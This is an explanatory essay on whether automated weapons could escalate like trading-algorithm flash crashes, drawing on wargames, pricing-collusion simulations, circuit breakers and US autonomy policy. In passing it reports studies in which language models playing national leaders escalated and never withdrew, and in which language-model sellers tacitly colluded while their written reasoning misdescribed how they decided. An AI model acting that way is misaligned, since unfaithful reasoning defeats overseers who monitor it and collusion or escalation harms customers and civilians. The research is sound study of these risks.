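Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms deployed close together during a crisis. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, by evading or by shooting before the enemy can destroy its swarm. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start the fighting. They argue that neither side can test such an encounter in advance.

Trading firms keep their code secret too, so secrecy is only part of the problem. Their programs interact in the market all day, and many faults show up while the damage is still small. Suppose two programs interact dangerously once in every 1,000 encounters. At 1,000 encounters a day, the fault will probably appear within a few days. Two fleets that meet 20 times a year would take 50 years on average to discover a fault that rare, and they would probably keep their most aggressive settings switched off in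 peacetime. Cyber defences are a partial exception, because they face real attacks every day.

### The pressure to be faster

Suppose two equally strong fleets each need ten seconds for an officer to approve a shot. A fleet that drops this check can fire first, so each has a reason to drop it. Once both drop it, they are equally strong again, but no one on either side can stop a mistake.

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, described this pressure in March 2016. Altmann and Sauer report that he said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the United States to reconsider.

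*A Stable Nuclear Future?* extends the argument to nuclear weapons. A country that expects to lose a conventional war at machine speed may worry that its nuclear forces will be destroyed before it can use them. It might automate more of the launch process, keep its weapons on higher alert, let field commanders decide whether to fire, or plan to strike first. Any of these would leave fewer steps between an accident and a nuclear attack.

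Speed also creates risks for the side that gains it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz told a seminar, summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, that fighting at machine speed can help a side win a conflict sooner but can also make it lose sooner. Altmann and Sauer accept that the danger of shooting down one's own aircraft at high speed gives armed forces a reason to keep people in the chain of command. In the example of the two fleets, dropping the check makes sense only if the advantage of firing first outweighs the harm from mistakes that the officers would have caught.

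Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, objects that many of the pessimistic arguments assume armed forces will act against their own interests. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders want to keep control over escalation. Faster warning software might even give leaders longer to think. Horowitz says there is no evidence yet to decide between the two sides, and suggests that each may be right at a different time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, so the danger should be greatest early on. That is a reasonable guess, but a serious crisis could still come during the early period.

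The United States has promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control such weapons. Neither commitment covers jammers, air defences or cyber defences, where the pressure to be faster is strongest.

### What governments can do that traders can't

Nobody could have told all the sellers in the 2010 flash crash to stop. But in a clash between two countries, two governments command nearly all the weapons. Each can order its forces to cease fire and can call the other, if its communications still work and the fighting lasts long enough for the order to matter.

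A government can also decide how to interpret a clash. It can call an exchange of fire an accident, keep it secret or ignore it, whereas a fund that has borrowed too much must sell when prices fall, whatever its manager thinks of the reason. During the Cold War, sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded by mistake both produced false warnings of a nuclear attack. Altmann and Sauer point out that people had time to find such errors, because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours.

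*A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that accidents have often raised tensions between countries, but that no known war has started by accident. This is encouraging evidence about governments, though in those incidents someone had time to think. It is relevant to what leaders might do after an automated clash, if they regain control before losses are severe.

Armed forces also expect deception, whereas the simulated traders who learned from the order book treated fake orders as real. Training against decoys should make a force harder to provoke. But the Syrian crews in 1982 were already at war with a skilled enemy, and they still fired at drones. Suspicion can also prolong a clash, because a force that expects tricks may not trust a genuine ceasefire.

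### When it pays to stop

Suppose two countries' automated defences and drones have started shooting at each other, and each government can now halt its own systems or let them continue. The table shows what each outcome is worth to three kinds of government, in arbitrary units.

| You | The enemy | If you want a war | If you want a local win | If you fear a wider war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Halts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
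| Continue | Halts | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Continue | Continues | 2 | −6 | −6 |
| Halt | Continues | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A government that wants a war would rather both sides keep fighting than both stop, so it will fight on whatever the enemy does.

A government that wants a local win does better by continuing, whatever the enemy does. Continuing gets it 4 instead of 0 if the enemy halts, and −6 instead of −10 if the enemy continues. Two such governments therefore both continue and get −6 each, although each would get 0 if both halted.

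A government that fears a wider war doesn't want to exploit the enemy's halt, because winning the skirmish isn't worth the risk. But it will still continue if it expects the enemy to continue. With these numbers, it should halt only if it thinks the enemy is more than two-thirds likely to halt too.

For the fighting to stop, then, each government must prefer a halt to having the last shot, not just to a continued exchange. Each must also be fairly confident that the other feels the same way.

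How confident a government must be that the enemy will halt depends heavily on how much the government would lose by halting while the enemy continues. If that loss were 7 instead of 10, a government that fears a wider war would need only a one-third chance that the enemy will halt. If the loss were below 6, the government should halt whatever it expects the enemy to do. The size of this loss depends partly on whether anyone has died.

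### Losing a drone or losing a crew

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave the same invented crisis to seven teams, totalling 28 people with military experience. In it, a country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

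All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. The drone teams suggested measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. Some of their members joked about the loss. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three that had lost a crew.

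Seven games are very few, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they too chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This held even when the pilot had survived, so deaths don't explain the whole difference.

Katunia never got to respond in either study, so both studies measured one side's first reaction rather than an exchange. The players also came from the military, and elected leaders may pay more attention to public opinion. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a country keeps losing drones, and one of the drone teams threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again.

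Two real incidents fit the pattern, though they differ in more than whether the aircraft was crewed. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a drone worth about $130 million. The two countries were already at odds over President Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear agreement. Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due. He said a general had told him that 150 people would die, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyber-attack instead.

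The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump gave a similar explanation, saying that "we had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference. But he said the number of Iranians who would die also mattered, and a single case cannot show which consideration was decisive. Either way, he had time to ask how many would die, whereas an automatic counter-attack would have gone ahead unless someone had written a similar test into its rules beforehand.

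The same limit applies to Lin-Greenberg's findings. People respond more mildly to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, but a program that fires back at whatever fired on it will respond to both losses in the same way unless its designers make it distinguish between them.

Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether the total danger falls depends on which effect is larger. For example, if a switch to drones raises incidents from 10 to 30 a year and cuts the chance that each one escalates from 2 to 1 per cent, the expected number of escalations rises from 0.2 to 0.3 a year. If the chance falls to 0.5 per cent instead, the expected number drops to 0.15.

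### Language models as national leaders

Leaders might one day ask software whether to halt. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each turn, the two models in a crisis assessed the situation, predicted each other's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided.

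The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. In terms of the payoff table, the models acted more like governments that want a local win than like ones that fear a wider war. The design may have encouraged this, because every game ended with a winner.

Payne also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the affected model was told that the change was an accident. Its opponent was shown an attack and had to infer the intention behind it, as a government would after an automated clash.

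These games are evidence about deliberate choice. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly 2,400 per turn. Some scenarios set a deadline, and one model that had been passive without one became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when the deadline meant defeat. But the deadline existed only in the scenario, and the models still wrote out their reasoning before they acted. An air-defence battery in automatic mode does no comparable reasoning between detecting a target and firing. The games therefore cannot show whether two such systems would drive each other to escalate, or how quickly.

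### Where each case holds

The case for instability is strongest when both sides lose by waiting. If neither side's forces could survive a first attack, each has a reason to exploit the other's malfunction at once and to drop any check that takes ten seconds. A spiral of escalation also requires both sides to have systems that respond automatically. Altmann and Sauer expect no such spiral against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

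The case for stability holds only if forces can survive a first attack and governments fear a wider war more than they value a local win. The clash must also be slow or small enough for those governments to regain control, and each must be able to see that the other has stopped. That may be difficult if jamming has cut off their sensors and radio links.

Two governments can also move from one situation to the other within a single clash. If each side loses only a few drones in the first minute, halting has little downside and both may risk it. If one side loses a ship with 300 sailors on board, halting first has a much greater downside, even for a government that never wanted the fight.

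## Could learning systems settle into restraint without agreeing to it?

Two automated systems might hold back from attacking each other without any agreement between their governments, because each has learned that the other retaliates. Evidence that programs can learn this kind of restraint comes from simulations in which programs that set prices often learn to keep them high. Economists call this tacit collusion, coordination that benefits the parties without any agreement or message between them. The runaway book prices on Amazon, by contrast, came from fixed rules. Tacit collusion is bad for customers, but similar behavior between armed forces could prevent a war.

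### Why a seller might not undercut

Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15 that day. The other responds with a two-day price war, in which both earn $6 a day. The undercutter makes $27 over the three days instead of $30, so undercutting doesn't pay. It would pay if the price war lasted only one day ($21 over two days instead of $20), or if the seller cared little about later earnings.

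People can work this out in advance. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple programs could discover it by trial and error.

In the main experiment, two programs sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round, each chooses one of 15 prices without seeing the other's choice for that round. If both charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither could earn more that round by changing only its own price. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

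Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous round, so it can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It learns by a method called Q-learning. For every situation and every price it could charge, a table holds an estimate, *Q*, of the profit to come, which makes 3,375 entries. After each round the program corrects the entry it has just used:

new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (*π* + *δ* × best next *Q*)

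Here *π* is the profit just earned, and the best next *Q* is the highest entry for the situation the program now faces. The learning rate *α* is 0.15, and *δ*, the weight on the future, is 0.95. If the old entry is 6.00, the profit 0.30 and the best next entry 6.20, the new estimate is 0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.19. The program moves the entry 15 per cent of the way towards that estimate, to about 6.03.

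This formula does not describe the rival. But if the rival tends to retaliate, undercutting leads to situations with low entries, so the entry for undercutting gradually falls too.

The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but sometimes it tries one at random. The chance of a random choice starts at 100 per cent, falls to 67 per cent after 100,000 rounds and is below 2 per cent after a million. Over a whole run, each program makes about 250,000 random choices.

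### What the programs learned

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain:

*Δ* = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist would. The average gain over 1,000 runs was 0.85, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 when the team varied the learning rate and the amount of experimentation. The average fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

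The team then froze the learned strategies and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. In a typical case, both programs had settled at 1.78. The other program cut its own price in the next round by about 13 per cent, to 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the first program's long-run profit by three to four per cent on average.

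The programs also behaved as the theory predicts when retaliation could not work. Without memory of past prices, they earned little more than competitive profits. When *δ* was 0.35, so future losses hardly counted, the profit gain was only 0.16.

With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which is about 19 months at one round a minute, though they started to earn extra profit much earlier. The survey *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment in which a version with a neural network learned to collude faster but earned slightly lower profits.

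### Petrol stations, language models and traders

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Nobody outside the industry knew which stations had bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the team used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to correct for this.

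In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors found that margins rose by nine per cent at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had a competitor nearby. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent when both did. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, it should also have raised them at stations without competitors. The pattern fits tacit collusion, but the economists had to infer which stations used the software and could not observe how it worked, so they could not check for retaliation.

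Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn how to set a price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) found that models acting as sellers quickly reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Concern about starting a price war seems to have contributed to the high prices.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers, and compared the models' written reasoning with what drove their prices. The written reasoning of the model that colluded most was accurate about its cooperative aims but not about how it reached its decisions. The model whose reasoning described its decisions most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level. So reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect collusion,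 and presumably would not be enough to confirm restraint either.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) is the study closest to the markets where flash crashes happen. Its simulated traders know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Big orders move the price towards that value, which reduces everyone's profit, so the traders do best as a group if each trades cautiously.

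When random trading by others was light, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to retaliate with large orders if the price moved too far. They earned about three-quarters of the possible extra profit, which in this market was only about ten per cent more than under competition. When the team hid the previous round's price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

When random trading was heavy, the programs still earned extra profit but did not retaliate, even against a trader the team had forced to be aggressive. Aggressive orders sometimes lose a lot through bad luck. A program that suffers such a loss stops placing them, so it never learns that they are usually profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Their programs needed between 20 million and about 50 billion rounds to settle. At a thousand rounds a second, that would take between six hours and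 19 months.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that it makes no sense to call this collusion without agreement or intent. The label may matter in court, but an armed force would care about what the enemy's system does.

### Retaliation, or failure to explore?

Many economists doubt that learned punishment explains the high prices in these experiments. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, because they never learn how profitable undercutting is. In other studies, programs that could not punish each other also reached high prices. When Asker and co-authors let short-sighted programs update their estimates for prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level. Calvano's team replied, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, that this debate is about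 how programs explore, and that programs that explore at random do learn real collusion.

The most thorough test so far is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), in which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market. A forced price cut was followed by the same price war and recovery, and it lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But a forced price *rise*, which helps the rival, set off the same price war in 960 of the 1,024 pairs.

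Once learning stops, each situation leads to exactly one next situation, so the researchers could trace where all 225 situations end up. In 914 pairs of programs, every situation led back to the same prices. These pairs would have recovered from any disturbance, so their recovery after a price cut is weak evidence that the programs distinguish cheating from other disturbances.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They pointed out that after a small forced price cut, both programs cut further before recovering, which looks more like punishment than like a system drifting back to rest. But prices set from a table of 225 situations can move almost anywhere on the way back, so the extra cut doesn't prove that the programs were punishing each other.

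Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each program, assuming full knowledge of its table. On average, this plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the program's partner was earning. The gain was smaller, at 10.4 per cent, for five pairs trained until they were stable, as in the original study. The retaliation makes a crude, one-round cut unprofitable, but a rival that knows what to expect can still profit from cheating.

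The programs were also bad at detecting a real threat. The researchers paired them with a rival that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it and then competes forever. Within four rounds, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it.

The results also depend on the settings. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, the original team still found a profit gain of 0.70. The 2026 study measured prices instead of profits, on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly), and found a fall from 0.64 to 0.24 with the same amount of training. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude, and adds that no evidence shows firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

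High prices do occur in these simulations, and customers pay them whatever the cause. The cause matters much more for restraint between enemies. If each side holds back only because it has never found an attack that would benefit it, the restraint lasts until one side finds one.

### Five conditions

The market studies give some idea of what learned restraint requires, because the researchers removed or weakened several of the conditions.

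| Condition | Evidence from simulated markets |
|---|---|
| Many repeated encounters | Learning took about 850,000 rounds for Calvano and colleagues and at least 20 million for Dou and colleagues |
| Visible actions | Without sight of the last price, the traders' extra profit fell to zero |
| A stable opponent | With a new partner, the sellers' profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 |
| Comparable payoffs | When one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, the gain fell only to 0.71 |
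| Survivable mistakes | Not tested, because no price could put a seller out of business |

None of these experiments involved weapons, so applying them to armed forces is an inference. Keeping a high price corresponds to holding fire, undercutting to a surprise attack, and a price war to retaliation. The incentives have the same structure if both sides are better off holding fire than fighting and each would gain from a single unanswered attack.

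Military systems differ enormously in how often they interact. Two fleets that meet 20 times a year would take 42,500 years to reach 850,000 encounters. An adaptive jammer and an adaptive radio that complete 100 rounds a second would take less than two and a half hours. Restraint is therefore easiest to learn in electronic warfare, and perhaps in cyberspace.

But those are also the places where actions are hardest to see. A pricing program can read its rival's exact price, while a cyber defence may be unable to identify its attacker or even confirm that an attack happened. A radio link can fail because of a jammer, the weather or a fault. By analogy with the traders, systems in such conditions might become cautious through bad luck rather than by learning to retaliate, and an enemy could exploit that caution without being punished.

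Military opponents also change. Armed forces update their software partly to surprise the enemy, and any update can make a familiar opponent behave in unfamiliar ways. Calvano and colleagues found that even a competitor that entered and left at random, staying for at least 1,000 rounds on average, reduced the profit gain to below 0.60 and often made cheating profitable. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies pair identical or nearly identical programs, whereas real firms use different models, instructions and information. Rival armed forces probably differ even more.

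Unequal payoffs seem less of a problem when both sides gain from restraint. Sellers with very different costs still colluded, but both earned more at high prices. A government that wants territory more than it fears a war gains nothing from mutual restraint, so the market result does not cover its case.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Each pricing program made about 250,000 random choices, many of which undercut a competitor, and each choice lowered profit for a few rounds at most. No armed force would let a live missile battery fire at random to learn how the enemy reacts.

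### Training against an imagined enemy

Armed forces would therefore train such systems in simulations, where the agents can interact millions of times, observe everything and continue after every mistake. But the simulated opponent is only a guess at the real one.

Suppose country A trains its system against a model of country B's, and B secretly does the same with a model of A's. Each system may learn restraint towards its simulated opponent. But when the two systems meet, they have no shared history, however many rounds each has played in training. Each country decided what its simulated opponent would reveal, what goals it would have and how it would act, and may have been wrong about all three. The systems' mistakes, which did no harm in training, can now destroy ships.

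Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this in a market by pairing programs from separate training runs, with learning switched off. The average on their price scale fell from 0.67 to 0.13, even though the programs had all trained by the same method in the same market and so had more in common than two countries' systems would.

Programs that keep learning can rebuild the coordination. In the original experiment, programs given a new partner settled again in less than a tenth of the time they had first needed. That still took tens of thousands of rounds, which between armed forces would be real clashes.

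Calvano and colleagues point out that what a program learns by playing a board game against itself is useful against almost any opponent, because one player's gain is the other's loss. They contrast this with coordination on prices, which depends on the particular partner. If the same is true of weapons, systems trained in private simulation would fight well against strangers but hold back only with the partner they trained with. And if the simulation rewards only winning, the two sides have nothing to gain together, so they would not learn restraint at all.

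Language models might not need long training to settle into restraint, since they have already been trained on a great deal of text about threats and retaliation. But the models that played national leaders in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never chose accommodation or withdrawal, so a tendency to avoid price wars may not carry over to military conflict.

### When the punishment is the danger

Even if two systems did learn to deter each other, their readiness to retaliate could start a war by mistake. Dou and colleagues produced a similar mistake in a market by adding a random outside order that moved the price, although no trader had cheated. The trading programs did not react to an order worth 0.25 per cent of their usual trading. At 2.5 per cent they all retaliated, about as strongly as they did when the disturbance was several times larger, and every trader lost money in the next round.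 The military equivalent would be a sensor fault or a stray drone that sets off retaliation on both sides.

The pricing programs' retaliation was also out of proportion. The rival typically cut its price by about 13 per cent, whether the original cut was large or small. The smallest possible cut was about two per cent, so the response could be six times as big. A sixfold multiplier would be alarming in a loop between two armed forces. It did little harm in the market because the two programs had trained together, and their tables led prices back up within a few rounds. Two systems that have not trained together have no such path back.

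The reaction to price rises suggests another danger. A military system that learned to retaliate against any departure from the usual pattern might respond to a withdrawal or an unannounced ceasefire as it would to an attack.

A government could write the rule itself instead of hoping that training produces a good one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for their market, using a table the same size as the learned ones. Their hand-written program punished a rival for exactly as long as the undercutting lasted, then resumed cooperating. A military version could also cap the size of each response. But it would deter only an enemy who knew about the rule, and that enemy could also exploit it.

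## How do circuit breakers work, and what could replace them in war?

American exchanges don't rely on traders to restrain themselves, but use several kinds of circuit breaker.

| Circuit breaker | What sets it off | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Price band for one share | The price reaches a limit 5% above or below its average over the past five minutes (10% for most smaller companies) | Nobody can trade beyond the limit, and after 15 seconds there the share pauses for five minutes |
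| Market-wide halt, level 1 | The S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 2 | The fall reaches 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The fall reaches 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |
| Futures-exchange pause | Stop-loss orders that set each other off would push the price past a set range | Trading stops for a few seconds |

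The bands are wider for very low-priced shares, and they widen for large companies near the end of the day. The first two market-wide levels do not apply after 3:25 p.m. E-mini trading stops with share trading at all three levels.

Suppose a share has averaged $100 over the past five minutes. A large sell order can trade at any price down to $95. If it uses up every bid in that range, the rest of the order waits at $95, and trading pauses if no one buys it within 15 seconds. In 2010, before these price limits existed, some shares traded at one cent.

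While trading is stopped, programs can't respond to each other's trades, so the loop stops. Slower traders can still send orders. In the model by Paulin and colleagues, about 200 of the 2,500 fundamental traders would make a decision during a five-second pause like the one in 2010, and nearly all would during a five-minute pause.

People also need time to check whether the news is true or a program is faulty. Five seconds is too short for that, but 15 minutes would have been long enough to expose the false report of explosions at the White House in 2013. But if the bad news is true, a pause may not bring in any buyers.

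### How well the halts have worked

Before 2020, the American market-wide halt had been used only once, in 1997. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell seven per cent on four days, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. Trading stopped for 15 minutes each time, and the fall never reached 13 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and not caused a rush to sell beforehand.

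This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, and the exchanges were judging their own rules. The index still closed 12 per cent down on 16 March. Hui Chen, a finance professor quoted by MIT Sloan, asked whether it was necessary to pause the market so often during "a major fundamental shock".

The price bands for single shares did worse on 24 August 2015. The S&P 500 fell about five per cent at the opening, not enough for a market-wide halt, but the bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in more than 470 shares and funds. Pausing a share protected the people trading it but made trading harder in the exchange-traded funds that held it, because market makers price such a fund by adding up the prices of its shares. With some shares paused or not yet open, market makers couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and many stopped buying.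 Some funds lost more than a third of their price within minutes although their holdings had fallen much less.

China introduced a market-wide breaker with much tighter limits in January 2016. A five per cent fall stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a seven per cent fall ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the breaker's first day, the market reached the second limit within minutes of reopening after the first halt. On 7 January the same thing happened faster, and the day ended after about a quarter of an hour of trading. Regulators abolished the breaker that evening. Critics said the limits were too low and too close together, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry.

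### Racing to sell before the halt

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this rush mathematically. In the model, some investors have borrowed money to buy shares. They can't sell during a halt, however bad the news gets, so they sell beforehand if a halt looks likely. Their selling pushes the price towards the limit, which makes a halt even more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The model also predicts bigger price swings and a burst of trading as the limit approaches, and the paper's data support these predictions.

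An example with invented numbers shows why the rush to sell before a halt leads to more selling. A trader has to sell some shares by the end of the day. Selling them all at once would cost her an extra $500, because hurried orders push the price down. Being caught in a halt would cost her $5,000 on average. Waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of a halt is below ten per cent. Once it rises above that, she sells everything, which lowers the price, makes a halt more likely and gives the next trader more reason to sell.

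The model doesn't imply that exchanges should abolish circuit breakers. According to the abstract of an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker can leave investors better or worse off, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also finds that a halt triggered by volatility attracts the price less than one triggered by the size of the fall.

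Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a falling market to a bank run and call circuit breakers the standard but poorly understood remedy. In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they expect others to, and nobody wants to be the only one who waits. The comparison suggests that a compulsory pause can help because it makes everyone wait.

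### What a breaker needs

A breaker can make everyone wait because it meets four conditions:

1. An operator above all the parties enforces it.
2. Everyone goes by the same measurement.
3. It takes effect for everyone at once.
4. Nobody gains by ignoring it.

The exchange measures the market's fall using a published index and enforces a halt by refusing to match orders, which stops all trading at once. A trader gains nothing by ignoring the halt, because there is nobody to trade with.

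A halt can also cause problems if it doesn't take effect everywhere at once. During the 2010 crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on, so orders could go to markets with even fewer buyers. Regulators soon required that a pause in one share apply on every exchange. The funds of August 2015 had a similar problem, because they kept trading while some of their holdings could not.

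War normally meets none of these conditions. No authority can refuse to deliver a missile, and each side relies on its own sensors. A side that keeps firing during a pause gains an advantage by hitting an enemy that has stopped.

Even two governments that both wanted a breaker would have trouble building one without a shared measurement. Suppose A and B program their weapons to stop for five minutes once the two sides have fired a combined 20 shots. Each side fires ten shots a minute. A's sensors detect all of B's shots, but B's detect only half of A's. After one minute, A has counted 20 shots and stops. B has counted only 15, so it fires five more over the next 30 seconds. B has followed the rule, but A sees it fire five shots after it should have stopped.

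A known limit might also produce a military version of the magnet effect, in which investors sell early because they expect a trading halt. If both sides expect the shooting to stop after 20 shots, each has a reason to fire its most important shots early. No experiment has tested whether this would happen.

The available substitutes therefore differ in how much they depend on the enemy, and in whether they can act before people do.

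| Substitute | When it acts | Needs the enemy's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits built into one's own weapons | At machine speed, during the exchange | No |
| Human approval above a threshold | The block is immediate, but the decision takes a minute or more | No |
| National policy on autonomous weapons | Before use, by requiring the limits above | No |
| Rules of conduct for encounters | At machine speed if both sides put them in their software | Yes |
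| Advance notices and closed areas | Before an encounter | Yes |
| Hotline | After the first exchange | Yes |
| US-China AI incident channel | After an incident | Yes |

### Limits on one's own weapons

A country can interrupt a loop without the enemy's help, because every round of the loop passes through its own systems. In the earlier example, A and B answered every salvo with twice as many missiles, and one accidental launch led them to fire all 200. Suppose A's software may fire only ten missiles before a person has to approve more. A fires 1, B answers with 2, A fires 4, B answers with 8, A fires the last 5 it is allowed, and B answers with 10. The exchange stops after 30 missiles, even though B has no limit.

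A delay works similarly. If A's software waits one minute before each counterattack, a round can't take less than a minute, however fast B is. With the booksellers' loop gain, a disturbance would grow about threefold in five minutes, instead of 1,250-fold in 30 seconds.

Limits on area and targets can break the loop altogether. A might let its weapons attack drones that enter its airspace, but not the bases that launched them. If B's automatic systems react only to attacks on those bases, A's weapons won't set them off. A limit that spares crewed ships and aircraft should also make B's leaders less likely to retaliate, since the officers in Lin-Greenberg's study reacted more mildly to the loss of a drone.

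All these limits carry risks. In the missile example, A has fired ten missiles and received 20. An enemy who knows about the cap can use decoys to make A reach it, then attack while A's officers are still deciding. A can reduce this danger by limiting only its counterattacks and not its interceptors. A ship that pauses its attacks can then still defend itself, so pausing unilaterally is much less risky than it would be if the ship had to stop using all its weapons.

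If nobody answers a request to approve a counterattack, perhaps because an officer is asleep or the radio link is jammed, the software should also make the counterattack wait. In 2003, a Patriot battery fired without approval and shot down an American F/A-18.

### American policy on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version calls for designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). That wording doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

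Another clause, closer to a circuit breaker, requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get operator input before continuing. This limit works at machine speed and doesn't depend on the enemy.

The directive places the weakest limits on systems whose feedback loops could run fastest. It does not apply to cyber weapons, and it exempts systems that only jam equipment, and some supervised defences against sudden attacks, from the review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons need.

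On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but a limited search found no report of a new version. The Pentagon may have finished one without announcing it.

The Pentagon revised its rules for choosing targets in April. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, the revised doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". Human monitoring gives little protection when a system responds in only a few seconds. However, the doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise such weapons.

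Congress may set firmer limits. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require people to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It requires tests against "adaptive adversaries", which could reveal some dangerous interactions before the weapons are used in battle. But the office that would oversee these tests faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and in the same draft the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

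The Pentagon wants many more autonomous weapons. It plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start operating by October 2027, according to an internal memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Under the memo, the command would rapidly build cheap unmanned forces on a large scale. More such weapons would mean more encounters in which the limits have to work.

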